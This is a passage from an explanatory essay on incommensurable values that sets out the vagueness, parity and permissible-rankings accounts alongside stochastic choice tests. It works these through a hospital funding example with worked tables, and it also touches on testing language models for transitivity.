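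The principle has several apparent counterexamples. Erik Carlson compared two alarm clocks that are identical except that one is waterproof. The ordinary clock is definitely not better, but it may be indeterminate whether being waterproof makes an alarm clock better. Broome replied that it can't be indeterminate whether a feature contributes to a thing's value.

Gustafsson avoids this reply with an example about two prospective cavaliers. One is definitely not bald, the other is borderline bald, and they are otherwise the same in every relevant way. Baldness definitely makes someone a worse cavalier. The borderline man is surely not the better cavalier, but since it is indeterminate whether he is bald, it should also be indeterminate whether he is worse. But the collapsing principle implies that he is definitely worse.

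Broome now admits that the principle has exceptions, having been convinced by an example from Luke Elson. Elson likes to holiday in large countries but doesn't care how large they are. Ireland is definitely not large, China definitely is, and France is borderline. The principle implies that France is definitely a better destination than Ireland, so France must be large. It also implies that China is definitely better than France, so France must not be large. Gustafsson thinks that Broome could escape the contradiction by letting a borderline large country count as better than one that isn't large, but Gustafsson still finds the principle implausible.

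In his chapter of the 2022 collection, Broome calls Elson's example highly contrived and suggests that the principle may hold in common cases. But Dorr and colleagues give a counterexample that uses an ordinary comparison, weight. A sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a statue, and at this moment it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The statue is definitely not lighter than the bronze it was first made of, and it is indeterminate whether it is heavier. The principle wrongly implies that it is definitely heavier.

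A weaker principle, which says only that A is definitely *at least as good* as B in the same circumstances, survives all these examples. Andersson and Herlitz, among others, have shown that it would still rule out definite incommensurability. Broome sees no independent reason to accept it. People who believe in incommensurability have a reason to reject it, because it comes close to inferring that A is at least as good as B from the fact that B isn't better, which they consider invalid. *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (2015) defends Broome's principle against most objections, but concludes that without a better argument for it the debate seems to reach a stalemate.

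### Broome's newer argument

Broome's 2022 chapter relies mainly on a different argument, about a value pump. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a student in wartime France must either stay with his mother or leave to join the Free French in Britain. Broome imagines that the student decides to stay on the first day, when he could leave by a reasonably safe route. The next day only a more dangerous route is open, and he takes it. Something seems to have gone wrong, because he could have taken the safer route.

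If both journeys are definitely incommensurable with staying, each choice was permissible, and Broome can't find a satisfactory explanation of the mistake. The student formed an intention when he decided to stay, and intentions tend to persist, but he is free to reconsider. He might have committed himself to his mother in Chang's sense, but he might also have drifted.

Vagueness offers an explanation. On every sharpening of "better", either the safe journey is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous one, so the student definitely made a wrong choice, even if it is indeterminate which one. The table works the same way. At every rate, either A+ is better than B or B is better than A, so a board that chose B over A+ and later A over B would definitely have made a mistake.

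Vagueness also comes in degrees. The safe journey has a stronger claim than the dangerous one to be better than staying, so the student should be less inclined to reject it. Broome argues that if both journeys were definitely incommensurable with staying, neither would have a stronger claim than the other.

This is the best argument for his view, but it gives the student little help while he is deciding. Broome denies that staying on the first day means the student ought to stay on the second. The student may reasonably regret staying and want to reverse that decision, even at some loss. So if he then leaves, he has definitely acted wrongly, yet there may have been no moment when anyone could have told him that what he was about to do was definitely wrong.

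Chang argues in her chapter of the same book that the student need not have made a mistake. She says hard choices let people change direction in life, even when they lose something by it. In 2005 she ruled out such sequences, but she now allows them unless the person has committed to the first option and so made it better. Broome's argument therefore won't persuade her, because it starts from the premise that the student made a mistake.

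### Settling the matter by a ruling

Constantinescu wrote in *Vague Comparisons* (2016) that Broome's account was still unpopular. By 2022, Chang thought most people writing about hard choices favoured some form of indeterminacy, particularly vagueness. Her main objection to these views concerns what happens when somebody simply makes a ruling.

If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can settle the question by stipulating that he counts as bald. But if the chair of the hospital board stipulates that programme A is better, the question of how the programmes compare seems as open as before. Chang calls this leftover question *resolutional remainder*.

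Some defenders of vagueness say that people resist settling hard comparisons arbitrarily because high stakes make them anxious, or because they know that sensible colleagues would rule differently. Chang answers that she is not describing a feeling. A teacher comparing two children's finger paintings may have almost nothing at stake, but she still can't settle which is more beautiful by picking one arbitrarily.

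Chang replies that anyone who says rulings fail in these cases because the questions are about value must explain why a ruling can settle other vague questions but not these. She adds that if no ruling can settle the supposed vagueness, it doesn't help explain why the choice is hard.

But a ruling can leave a question open even when a word is plainly vague. Suppose a hospital reserves a drug for the severely ill, and one patient is a borderline case. A ruling that he counts as severely ill settles how the staff will use the words, but not whether he should get the drug. Chang could say that these are separate questions and that the ruling settles only the first. A defender of vagueness can then say that the chair's ruling on the programmes likewise settles how the board will use "better", but not what it should fund.

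Dorr and colleagues make a related point about "good career". They imagine a series of gradually improving careers, alternating between music and law, in which each career seems neither better nor worse than the next. For any two neighbours, we are inclined to deny that one is good and the other isn't. But together, these denials imply that the last career can't be good unless the first one is, which is absurd. This is a sorites, so it must involve vagueness, yet an arbitrary ruling about where the good careers begin seems no more satisfying than one about which of two neighbours is better. Chang would disagree, since she thinks the line for a good life may well be arbitrary. Still, her test seems too uncertain to rule out vagueness in comparisons.

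### Someone whom sweetening leaves unmoved

Suppose the board ranks A+ above A but won't rank either against B. If it is merely ignorant, it can say that it doesn't know whether A+ or B is better, just as it did with A and B. But suppose it thinks there is an even chance that A is better than B by 1,000 units of value and an even chance that B is better by 1,000. A and B then have the same expected value. If A+ is worth one unit more than A, the board is just as unsure which programme is better, but A+ has an expected value one unit higher than B's, so a board that goes by expected value should choose A+. Ignorance can therefore explain why the board's judgement doesn't change, but not why its choice doesn't, unless its probabilities are too rough to give an exact expected value. An experiment might use this difference to separate ignorance from a preferential gap.

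A board that calls the programmes "equally good" may only be speaking loosely. Dorr and colleagues give the example of a hiring committee that says two candidates have equally good CVs. Nobody takes this to mean that teaching one more class would have made either candidate's CV the better one. If the board is using "equal" this loosely, a few more patients may be too small a difference to count. When asked to compare A+ with A, the board may switch to a finer standard, on which A and B may no longer be equal.

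On Broome's view, the board can be right to withhold judgement both times if it means only that neither programme is definitely better. The board would be wrong to conclude that A and B are definitely not equal, because they may be equal on some sharpenings. If it has to choose, it can take B over A+ without definitely making a mistake, although the sweetening makes that choice slightly harder to defend.

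## Several permissible rankings at once

Two members of the hospital's board may agree on every fact about programmes A and B and still disagree about which to fund, because one gives a little more weight to total benefit and the other to fair access. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz thinks neither has to be mistaken. A *permissible ranking* is a complete ordering of the options that a reasonable judge may hold. On his account, options are incommensurable when permissible rankings order them differently.

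### Required and permitted preferences

The account builds on Franz Brentano's 1889 claim that to call one good better than another is to say that it is correct to prefer it. In 2004 Joshua Gert added a distinction between preferences that a rational person must have and preferences that she merely may have. Gert pointed out that people rarely think of their own preferences as the only rational ones.

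Rabinowicz (2008), in *Value Relations*, uses this distinction to define how two options compare:

- A is better than B if every permissible ranking puts A above B.
- A and B are equally good if every permissible ranking ties them.
- A and B are on a par if some permissible ranking puts A above B and another puts B above A.

The definitions assume that the judges know what the options are like. Rabinowicz offers the third definition as an analysis of Chang's fourth relation, though Chang rejects this analysis.

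These definitions allow insensitivity to sweetening. Every permissible ranking puts A+ above A, but one of them may still put B above both. "Better" is also transitive because each ranking is. If every ranking puts x above y and y above z, then every ranking puts x above z.

To make room for incomparability, Rabinowicz also allows orderings that leave some pairs unranked. Two options are incomparable if every permissible ordering leaves them unranked, so that nobody may prefer either one or be indifferent. The careers of lawyer and clarinettist in Raz's example don't meet this demanding condition if a person may reasonably prefer either one, and they would then be on a par. Rabinowicz's most promising example is a mother who must choose which of her children to save. Any preference between them might be wrong, but he suspects that it would be morally wrong rather than irrational.

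### The hospital's choice in numbers

Where do the different rankings come from? Rabinowicz (2011), in *Value Relations: Old Wine in New Barrels*, suggests that there may be several equally justified ways of weighing the things that matter. Suppose programme A scores 10 on benefit and 4 on fairness, and B scores 6 and 8. A board member who gives benefit a weight of *w* gives fairness the remaining 1 − *w*, so her overall scores are:

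A: 10*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4 + 6*w*

B: 6*w* + 8(1 − *w*) = 8 − 2*w*

Suppose also that any weight on benefit from 0.4 to 0.6 is permissible. The two scores are equal when *w* is 0.5. Members with a lower weight rank B above A, and those with a higher weight rank A above B, so the programmes are on a par.

Now the supplier cuts its price and A's benefit rises to 10.4. This improved version, A+, scores 4 + 6.4*w*, which equals B's score when *w* is about 0.476.

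| Weight on benefit | A | A+ | B | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 6.40 | 6.56 | 7.20 | B, A+, A |
| 0.48 | 6.88 | 7.07 | 7.04 | A+, B, A |
| 0.50 | 7.00 | 7.20 | 7.00 | A+, then A and B tied |
| 0.60 | 7.60 | 7.84 | 6.80 | A+, A, B |

Sweetening A to A+ makes members whose weights lie between 0.476 and 0.5 switch from preferring B to preferring A+, and anyone at exactly 0.5, who was indifferent before, now prefers A+ too. But members below 0.476 still prefer B, so A+ is not better than B. Each member has a complete ranking with no preferential gap, and the insensitivity appears only in what all the permissible rankings agree on.

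A large enough improvement does make A better than B. If A's benefit is *b*, the rankings split at a weight of 4/(*b* − 2), which falls below 0.4 once *b* is above 12, so A needs more than two extra points of benefit. B becomes better once A's benefit falls below about 8.67.

At exactly 12, A ties with B at a weight of 0.4 and beats it at every other permissible weight. Rabinowicz would call A "at least as good as" B, although A is neither better than B nor equally good. He counts 15 possible relations between two options, one for each combination of attitudes that a judge might be permitted to have (preferring the first, preferring the second, being indifferent, or having none of these attitudes).

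The limit depends on how much disagreement is permissible. If the permissible weights ran only from 0.45 to 0.55, a benefit of about 10.9 would be enough. If 0.5 were the only permissible weight, A and B would be equally good, and any sweetening of one would make it better than the other.

It is hard to believe that 0.4 is a reasonable weight and 0.399 is not. In *Degrees of commensurability and the repugnant conclusion*, Hájek and Rabinowicz (2021) accept that the set of permissible rankings may itself be vague. If the lowest permissible weight is somewhere between 0.38 and 0.42, A needs a benefit of between about 11.5 and 12.5. Broome's collapsing principle would rule out a zone of definite parity with vague boundaries like these, so Rabinowicz needs the counterexamples to that principle to succeed.

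### The same table, read as vagueness

Broome could accept every number in the table, treat each weight as a sharpening of "better", and say it is indeterminate whether A is better than B. On Rabinowicz's account, it is false that A is better, because some permissible rankings put B first. A board member may still prefer A on this account, but she would be mistaken to say that A is better.

Hájek and Rabinowicz acknowledge that a theory of vagueness could use their model, and they don't claim to have refuted one. The arithmetic fits both readings equally well, but they prefer their own because they accept Brentano's idea and think people are free, within limits, to weigh things differently.

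They also answer Dorr and colleagues, who argued that ordinary comparatives such as "better" leave no room for incomparability. Their example is a society in which social standing depends only on descent. Ancestors "stand higher than" their descendants, and two people have equal standing only if they have the same ancestors. If two people come from unrelated families, neither stands higher than the other and they aren't equal, even though "stands higher than" is an everyday comparative and isn't vague. The example shows that a language could contain such a comparative, but not that "better" is one.

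### Why a range for each option is not enough

The hospital's figures show another problem with Gert's rule that one option is better than another only if its whole range lies above the other's. Across the permissible weights, A's score runs from 6.4 to 7.6 and A+'s from 6.56 to 7.84. These ranges overlap, so Gert's rule doesn't count A+ as better than A, even though every member scores it higher. The ranges don't show that a member who gives A a high score must give A+ an even higher one.

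Rabinowicz proves a more general result. Gert's rule can represent a case in which sweetening A fails to make it better than B, if B's range is wide enough, but not one in which sweetening B also fails to make it better than A. The sweetened version of the option with the higher upper limit must lie entirely above that limit, and therefore above the other option's whole range.

The hospital's choice is a case of this kind. If B's fairness rises from 8 to 8.4, a member with a weight of 0.6 gives it 6.96, still below A's 7.6. Complete rankings represent this easily, because each one fixes how a judge compares all the options together.

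### Degrees of commensurability and the jury in one head

Some pairs of incommensurable options seem closer to being ranked than others. Hájek and Rabinowicz judge that neither Einstein nor Bach was the greater genius. Favouring Einstein is a little easier when he is compared with Chopin, whose range was narrower than Bach's, and easier still when he is compared with Schumann. Einstein was clearly a greater genius than Salieri, at least the mediocre Salieri of the film *Amadeus*.

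They propose to measure this closeness by the proportion of permissible rankings that favour one option. An option is *almost better* if nearly all of the rankings, but not all, favour it. In the hospital case, if we count all the weights from 0.4 to 0.6 equally, A beats B on 50 per cent of them and A+ beats B on about 62 per cent. With a benefit of 11.9, the figure would be 98 per cent. So a sweetening too small to make A better than B can still bring it closer to being better.

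These percentages depend on what we count. Apart from ties, the permissible weights produce only three rankings of A, A+ and B. If we count rankings instead of weights, A beats B in one out of three and A+ beats B in two out of three. Hájek and Rabinowicz allow some rankings to count for more than others because they are more reasonable. But they infer how much each ranking should count from the comparisons people already accept, so the resulting degrees can summarise the board's judgements without giving it an independent reason to change them.

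Hájek and Rabinowicz compare the permissible rankings to the members of a jury. The jury may be a real board, but they think the comparison also fits one person who is torn, as if she had "a group of somewhat conflicting 'jurors'" in her head. Her hesitation over a choice would then reflect how evenly the jurors split. Chawla and colleagues test a related idea by fitting several orderings to a language model's choices. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, explores an AI agent built as an ensemble whose members could disagree.

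### Whether permissible preference explains betterness

In her reply to Gert, Chang objects that how two options compare is a separate question from how a person should respond to them. She thinks any connection between the two needs an argument and can't be established by definition. For example, *satisficers* hold that a person may sometimes choose a worse option if it is good enough. They may be wrong, but they don't seem to have misunderstood the word "better".

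Rabinowicz answers with an example from Michael Slote, who defends satisficing. A hotel manager gives a poor family an ordinary room instead of the presidential suite. The suite is better accommodation, but the ordinary room may shelter the family just as well, and shelter is what they need. The manager therefore doesn't prefer an option that is worse in the respect that matters. This explains the hotel case, but a satisficer who compares two options in the same respect and still says the worse one is good enough has not obviously contradicted herself.

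Rabinowicz's account may also be circular, because if preferring A to B involves judging that A is better, the account explains betterness in terms of itself. In *Values Compared*, Rabinowicz (2009) thinks he could accept the circularity alone, since learning how betterness and preference are connected would still be informative. Parity is a bigger problem for this view of preference. If A and B are on a par, A isn't better, so a permissible preference for A would involve a false judgement, and it is hard to see how such a preference could be permissible.

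He therefore needs a kind of preference that doesn't include this judgement. In 2008 he described preferences as dispositions to choose after weighing reasons. He has also suggested that a preference might be more like a perception, in which A appears better to someone who may not believe that it is.

A person who weighs the reasons and favors A must still think that A has the stronger case. Rabinowicz replies that this person can regard her own weighting as optional. For example, a board member who gives benefit a weight of 0.55 can find the case for A stronger, accept that a colleague who gives it 0.45 is equally reasonable, and so deny that A is better.

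This seems right, but it shifts the question to what makes a weighting permissible. Nobody may weigh a slightly shorter bus ride above a thousand lives. If the only reason is that saving the lives is better, the explanation is circular after all. Rabinowicz can say that the lives themselves require the preference, not the fact that saving them is better. But he treats requirement as a basic idea, so his theory gives the board no method for finding the limits of permissible weights.

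He admitted another weakness in 2008. Many philosophers think "better" is transitive because of what it means, as "longer" is. On his account, "better" is transitive only because permissible preferences are, and the transitivity of preferences looks like a rule of rationality that people could break. His 2011 paper avoids this by redefining preference. A person favours each option to some degree, and she prefers A to B if she favours A to a greater degree. "Greater" is transitive because of what it means, so preference is too.

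The new definition also makes incomparability easier to find. People admire Isaac Newton and Mother Teresa in such different ways that it may be impossible to say which they should admire more. But the definition removes any essential connection between preference and choice, so an observer who sees only someone's choices learns less about their preferences.

Carlson (2007), in *Parity Defined in Terms of Betterness*, defines parity using only "better", without appealing to permissible preferences. One of his conditions is that neither option is better, but some third option is better than one of them and only just fails to be better than the other. In the hospital case, the version of A with a benefit of exactly 12 is such an option, since it is better than A and any improvement would make it better than B. His definition isn't circular, because he doesn't try to explain betterness. But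 he relies on Chang's chaining argument to show that options meeting the definition are comparable, and that argument is open to the objections from Elson and Boot.

### Three consistent rankings and a majority cycle

If the board decides each comparison by majority, and each member ranks programmes using two criteria and a single weight between them, the majority's preferences can't form a cycle. Suppose an odd number of members are lined up by the weight they give to benefit. For any two programmes, the members who prefer one are all on the same side of some point in the line, so a majority always includes the middle member. If no member ranks two programmes equally, the majority's verdicts match the middle member's ranking.

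A third criterion changes this. Suppose the board is now comparing three different programmes for benefit, fairness and how soon they could open.

| Programme | Benefit | Fairness | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Three members each give a weight of 0.6 to a different criterion and 0.2 to each of the others. The member who cares most about benefit scores programmes A, B and C at 2.4, 2.0 and 1.6, and so ranks them ABC. The member who cares most about fairness ranks them BCA, and the one who cares most about speed ranks them CAB.

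| Comparison | ABC | BCA | CAB | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | B | A | A wins 2 to 1 |
| B or C | B | B | C | B wins 2 to 1 |
| C or A | A | C | C | C wins 2 to 1 |

Each of the three members is consistent, but majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. This is Condorcet's voting paradox. If the members' rankings are the only permissible ones, no programme is better than another, because no comparison is unanimous. "Better" would form a cycle only if the board mistakenly treated a majority of the rankings as if it were all of them. On Hájek and Rabinowicz's view, the board should instead say that A is almost better than B, if two thirds is a large enough majority.

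A series of "almost better" steps can even lead to something that every judge considers worse. If we add a programme D, a slightly worse version of A that each member ranks just below it, the rankings become ADBC, BCAD and CADB. Two of the three members prefer C to A, two prefer B to C, and two prefer D to B. A board that followed these majorities from A to C to B to D would end up with a programme that all its members consider worse than A. Larger majorities don't prevent this if the series is longer. With 101 options and 100 rankings, every step can be an improvement according to 99 rankings even though the last option is below the first in all 100.

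Hájek and Rabinowicz apply this result to a puzzle from Derek Parfit about a series of populations, each much larger than the one before but with slightly worse-off members. Each step seems to be an improvement, yet the series ends with a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that some of the steps are only almost improvements, so the last population can be worse than the first. Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2024), in *Incommensurability, the sequence argument, and the Pareto principle*, call the idea of degrees a step forward, but argue that using it to avoid the unwelcome conclusion has serious drawbacks, partly because another argument reaches the same conclusion from weaker assumptions.

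The three rankings of A, B and C can also produce a cycle in choice probabilities. If a judge answers each question by picking one of these rankings at random and following it, she will choose A over B two thirds of the time, and likewise B over C and C over A.

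## Which patterns of choice incommensurability can produce, and which it cannot

A person who prefers neither of the hospital's programmes will still name one if the question accepts only "A" or "B". Suppose she prefers A+ to A but has preferential gaps between A and B and between A+ and B. Forced choice hides both gaps because, as *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* (2010) explains, the format makes every set of answers complete. For those two pairs, an observer sees only which option she picks when she has no preference. Some experiments avoid this. In *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021), for example, people could choose more than one item from a menu.

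### Answering without a preference

She could toss a coin. If a researcher asks about each pair once, she chooses A+ over A on the merits and tosses the coin for each of the other two pairs, so four results are equally likely.

| A or B? | A+ or B? | What her three choices look like |
|---|---|---|
| A | A+ | the ranking A+, A, B |
| B | A+ | the ranking A+, B, A |
| B | B | the ranking B, A+, A |
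| A | B | a cycle: A+ over A, A over B, B over A+ |

So she produces a cycle a quarter of the time, although her preferences contain none. Someone who tossed a coin for all three questions would produce cycles as often, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. Counting cycles therefore can't distinguish a person with one firm preference and two gaps from a person with no preferences.

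The direction of the cycles can. Her cycles always run the same way, because the opposite cycle would require her to choose A over A+. If even one of the three preferences is firm, people who answer the other comparisons at random for lack of a preference won't produce both cycles equally often, though some researchers have assumed they should.

She might instead habitually take the first option listed whenever she has no preference. If one question lists A before B and another lists B before A+, she chooses A over B and B over A+. She still chooses A+ over A, which completes a cycle that she will repeat whenever she gets the same three questions. If the researcher reverses both lists, her choices fit the ranking A+, B, A. Across the two orders, she chooses each option in these two pairs half the time, as she would on average if she tossed a coin.

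A more thoughtful habit can also lead to a cycle. Manzini and Mariotti (2004), in *How vague can one be?*, describe someone who judges options by fairness and turns to efficiency only when fairness doesn't rank them. Suppose a hospital board that chooses this way thinks a mobile clinic is fairer than a new scanner, but can't rank an interpreting service against either on fairness, because the service helps a different disadvantaged group. The scanner is more efficient than the interpreting service, which is more efficient than the clinic. The board will then choose the scanner over the interpreting service, the interpreting service over the clinic, and the clinic over the scanner. Its choices form a cycle even though its fairness and efficiency rankings are both transitive.

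A habit avoids cycles if it follows a complete ranking that agrees with all the chooser's firm preferences. In the original hospital case, someone who always took the programme with the larger total benefit would choose A+ over A, A over B and A+ over B. *Randomization vs. Selection* shows that systematic randomising between noncomparable options may lead to a chain of decisions that loses money, and that deliberate selection can avoid the loss.

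On Rabinowicz's account, she could also draw one of the permissible rankings and follow it. If she keeps the same ranking for all three questions, her answers will be consistent, though she may give different ones next week. If she draws a new ranking for each question, she can produce the same cycle as the coin-tosser. With the hospital weights from the previous section, half of the rankings put A above B and about 38 per cent put B above A+, so the cycle would occur about 19 per cent of the time.

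### Three tests of choice probabilities

One set of answers gives little information, so researchers estimate choice probabilities. P(x over y) is the probability that a person chooses x when offered x and y. Suppose our chooser always takes A+ over A, takes A over B 52 per cent of the time, and A+ over B 55 per cent. Researchers commonly apply three conditions to probabilities like these.

| Condition | What it requires | With A+ as x, A as y and B as z |
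|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | If P(x over y) and P(y over z) are both at least ½, P(x over z) is at least ½ | 0.55 is more than 0.5, so it holds |
| Strong stochastic transitivity | If P(x over y) and P(y over z) are both at least ½, P(x over z) is at least as large as the larger of them | 0.55 is less than 1, so it fails |
| Triangle inequality | P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1 | 1 + 0.52 − 0.55 = 0.97, so it holds |

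*Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026) explains that strong transitivity follows if choices depend only on how far apart the options are on a single scale. If A is at least level with B on the scale, then A+, a slightly improved version of A, is at least as far above B as it is above A. So anyone who always chooses A+ over A must also always choose A+ over B. In a choice between total benefit and fair access, a slightly cheaper supplier for option A would then be enough to make them always choose it over B.

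The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen objected to strong transitivity on these grounds in 1958. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) also retells a version by Leonard Savage, in which a child can't decide between a bicycle and a pony. The shop owner brings out a second bicycle, identical except for a bell. The child still can't decide between the new bicycle and the pony, but immediately picks the bicycle with the bell over the one without. Strong transitivity rules out this pattern, which is insensitivity to sweetening.

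Weak transitivity is a test for a single ranking with random slips. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) proves that if each option has one score, and each choice adds independent noise of the same kind to both scores, then weak transitivity holds whenever no two options have the same score. The psychologist Amos Tversky wrote in 1969 that inconsistency alone can't explain violations of weak transitivity, which is right if "inconsistency" means random slips from one ranking. But someone who draws at random from the three rankings in the previous section's voting paradox also violates it, even though each ranking is transitive. *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data* therefore recommends abandoning weak transitivity as a model of transitive individual preferences.

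It endorses a model in which a person's choices come from a mixture of rankings. Any such mixture obeys the triangle inequality. Each choice counts as 1 if a given ranking agrees with it and 0 if not, so the inequality could fail for that ranking only if it put x above y and y above z but didn't put x above z. No ranking does that, so every ranking satisfies the inequality, and so does any average of them.

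The coin-tosser's probabilities satisfy it too. She chooses A over B half the time and A+ over B half the time, as would someone who drew equally often from the rankings A+ > A > B and B > A+ > A. To tell the two people apart, an observer would have to look at whole sets of answers, because the coin-tosser can produce a cycle and someone who keeps one ranking for all three questions never does.

Choice rates of exactly ½ fall on the boundary of these tests. The coin-tosser fails weak transitivity as He and Natenzon define it, with "at least ½". She chooses A over B half the time and B over A+ half the time, so the definition requires her to choose A over A+ at least half the time, and she never does. She would pass a version that counted only rates above ½. She satisfies the triangle inequality, but only just, because 1 + ½ − ½ is exactly 1, the most the inequality allows.

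In practice, she will rarely choose each option exactly half the time. If she happens to choose A over B 52 times in 100 and B over A+ 52 times in 100, she fails both weak transitivity and the triangle inequality. A small violation may therefore be luck, and a researcher needs a statistical test to rule that out. Reading the probabilities directly from a language model removes the luck, but a slight bias towards one word or position could still produce a small violation.

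### Hard comparisons that have an answer

Failing strong transitivity is a sign of insensitivity to sweetening, but people also fail it when there is plainly a correct ranking. Tversky and Russo asked prison inmates in Michigan which of two rectangles had the larger area. Of three rectangles that He and Natenzon discuss, two had equal areas but different shapes, and the inmates chose each half the time. The third was slightly larger than both. The inmates chose it 85 per cent of the time over the rectangle with a similar shape, but only 67 per cent of the time over the one with a different shape. Strong transitivity requires at least 85 per cent in both comparisons, so their choices failed it even though the areas were commensurable.

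Female túngara frogs violate strong transitivity too, when they choose mates by their calls. So the violation doesn't require any grasp of competing values.

He and Natenzon study a model that fits all these cases:

P(x over y) = F( [u(x) − u(y)] / d(x, y) )

Here u gives the value of each option and d measures how different the two options are. F is an increasing function that turns the result into a probability, which is one half when the values are equal. A given difference in value is easier to notice between similar options than between very different ones. A defender of trichotomy can therefore say that A+ is slightly better than B, and that people choose it only 55 per cent of the time because the two programmes are so hard to compare.

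The model implies a condition between weak and strong transitivity, called *moderate* transitivity. If P(x over y) and P(y over z) are both at least ½, then P(x over z) must be greater than the smaller of them, unless all three probabilities are equal. The rectangle choices satisfy this condition, because 67% is more than 50%, and so do our chooser's, because 55% is more than 52%. The coin-tosser violates it. Under the model, if A and B have exactly the same value, sweetening A must make people at least slightly more likely to choose it over B, but she still chooses it with probability ½.

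In principle, then, an experiment could separate a preferential gap from a true ranking that is hard to see. In practice, the model allows the increase to be as small as we like, and a finite set of answers can only show that it is smaller than some amount, not that it is zero. It is therefore important to try larger improvements too.

Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, think it much more reasonable to call the coin-tosser indecisive than indifferent. Like the small-improvement argument, their reasoning rules out exact ties but not a hidden ranking of the kind He and Natenzon describe.

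Their formal test for indecision also depends only on whether a person ever chooses an option, not how often. Anyone who gives every answer some chance passes trivially, and indifference alone could explain their choices. This is a problem for testing language models, which typically give each permitted answer at least a little probability. A researcher would first have to decide how rare a choice must be to count as a slip.

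Chawla and colleagues found that language models violate strong transitivity even when they compare the populations of US cities, so a violation in a moral task is weak evidence of incommensurability by itself. It is better evidence against the hypothesis that each option has a single score with independent noise. Chawla and colleagues call models with such scores "random utility models", but the "general random utility model" that Wasson and colleagues test is a mixture of rankings and needn't satisfy strong transitivity.

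### How firm a cycle can be

Since P(x over z) is 1 − P(z over x), we can rewrite the triangle inequality as a limit on cycles:

P(x over y) + P(y over z) + P(z over x) ≤ 2

When choices come from sampled rankings, the probabilities of the three choices in a cycle can't add up to more than 200 per cent, so they can't all exceed two thirds. The three rankings in the voting paradox reach this limit. A cycle with 60 per cent for each choice is possible, but one with 70 per cent is not. A cycle with some weaker choices can also exceed the limit, since 95, 60 and 50 per cent add up to 205.

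Choices can violate the triangle inequality without forming a cycle. Suppose someone always chooses A+ over A and A over B, but chooses A+ over B only half the time. Her choices satisfy weak transitivity, but the left-hand side of the triangle inequality is 1 + 1 − ½ = 1.5, which exceeds the limit of 1. Preferential gaps can't explain this either. If she prefers A+ to A and A to B, and her preferences are transitive, then she prefers A+ to B, so she has no preferential gap between them.

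For up to five options, the triangle inequality is a complete test of whether a mixture of rankings could have produced the probabilities. With more options there are further conditions, and a person with transitive preferences and some gaps can violate them by tossing a coin wherever there is a gap. For example, suppose a hospital has three basic programmes and three expanded ones, each set numbered 1 to 3. The chooser prefers each expanded programme to the basic programmes with different numbers, but has a gap between the two programmes with the same number. Tossing a coin between programmes with the same number would then violate the further conditions.

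A ranking that respects these preferences must put expanded 2 above basic 1 and expanded 1 above basic 2. If it also puts basic 1 above expanded 1, it must put expanded 2 above basic 2, and likewise expanded 3 above basic 3. So each such ranking puts the basic programme higher in at most one of the three same-number pairs. Flipping the coin selects the basic programme in one and a half of them on average, which no mixture of these rankings can match. Wasson and colleagues compare seven moral principles, so a failure of their mixture test wouldn't by itself rule out transitive preferences with gaps.

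Even a perfectly firm cycle can come from a fixed habit, as with the person who takes the first option listed. Reordering the options would reveal that habit, because the person's choices would change with the order. The board that uses fairness first and efficiency second would keep the same cycle however the programmes were listed.

Ignorance can also produce a firm cycle. Suppose someone thinks each of the three rankings in the voting paradox has a one-in-three chance of being correct. She then thinks A is probably better than B, B is probably better than C, and C is probably better than A. Her beliefs are consistent, but if she chooses whichever option is more likely to be better, she will follow the cycle every time. This is a poor rule because it ignores how much better one option might be than the other. Choosing by expected value would avoid the cycle.

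### What none of the accounts excuses

All the accounts agree that A+ is better than A, so someone who regularly chooses A over A+ is making a mistake if the description makes the improvement clear. Choosing A occasionally may be a slip. Ok and Tserenjigmid consider a person who chooses one option 99 per cent of the time, and find it more plausible to attribute the other 1 per cent to mistakes or changing moods than to indifference.

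The same distinction applies to position effects. If neither A nor B is better, choosing whichever comes first is harmless. But if position changes the choice between A+ and A, the model is letting order override a good reason to choose A+. Wasson and colleagues note that human moral judgements also shift with the order of scenarios, but this doesn't make the error any more reasonable.

Insensitivity to sweetening should also end when the improvement is large enough. With the weights in the previous section, A becomes better than B once A's benefit score rises above 12. Suppose a chooser still chooses each half the time when A's score is 30. We could defend this as a draw from permissible rankings only if we accepted rankings that give benefit a weight of less than one seventh.

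Incomparability can explain insensitivity even to large improvements, because a rule that never trades one value against another leaves some options unranked however much one of them improves. But such a rule, like the two-number rule in the first section, ranks too few options to be plausible. None of the accounts specifies exactly how large an improvement must be to decide the choice, so a researcher has to try several sizes.

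A cycle of considered judgements is also harder to excuse than a cycle of forced choices. Suppose a chooser can answer "neither is better", takes time to think, and still says that A is better than B, B than C, and C than A, all in the same respect. A preferential gap can't explain this, because someone with a gap between two options doesn't judge either to be better. If "better" is vague, every way of making it precise makes at least one of the three judgements false. If several rankings are permissible, each judgement requires every permissible ranking to agree with it, and no ranking can agree with all three.

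The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels deny that "better than" is transitive, so they would not accept that the judgements must contain a mistake. Their claim differs from incommensurability because it allows a cycle in which one option really is better than the other in every comparison.

The table assumes that "better than" is transitive and that the chooser understands the options. "Yes" means that the account can explain the pattern, even if some choices in it are mistaken.

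| Pattern | Incomparability or parity, with picking | Drawing from several permissible rankings | A true ranking that the chooser doesn't know | "Better" is vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B one day, B over A the next | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| An even split with B, both before and after a small sweetening | yes | yes, if no ranking in use puts B between A+ and A | yes, if the increase is too small to detect | yes |
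| Strong transitivity fails | yes | yes | yes, if different kinds of option are harder to compare | yes |
| An occasional cycle of A+ over A, A over B and B over A+ | yes | yes, with a new ranking for each question | yes, but one choice is wrong | yes, but it is definite that some choice is wrong |
| A cycle in which every choice exceeds two thirds | only with a fixed habit | no | only with a fixed habit, or by always taking what is probably better | only with a fixed habit |
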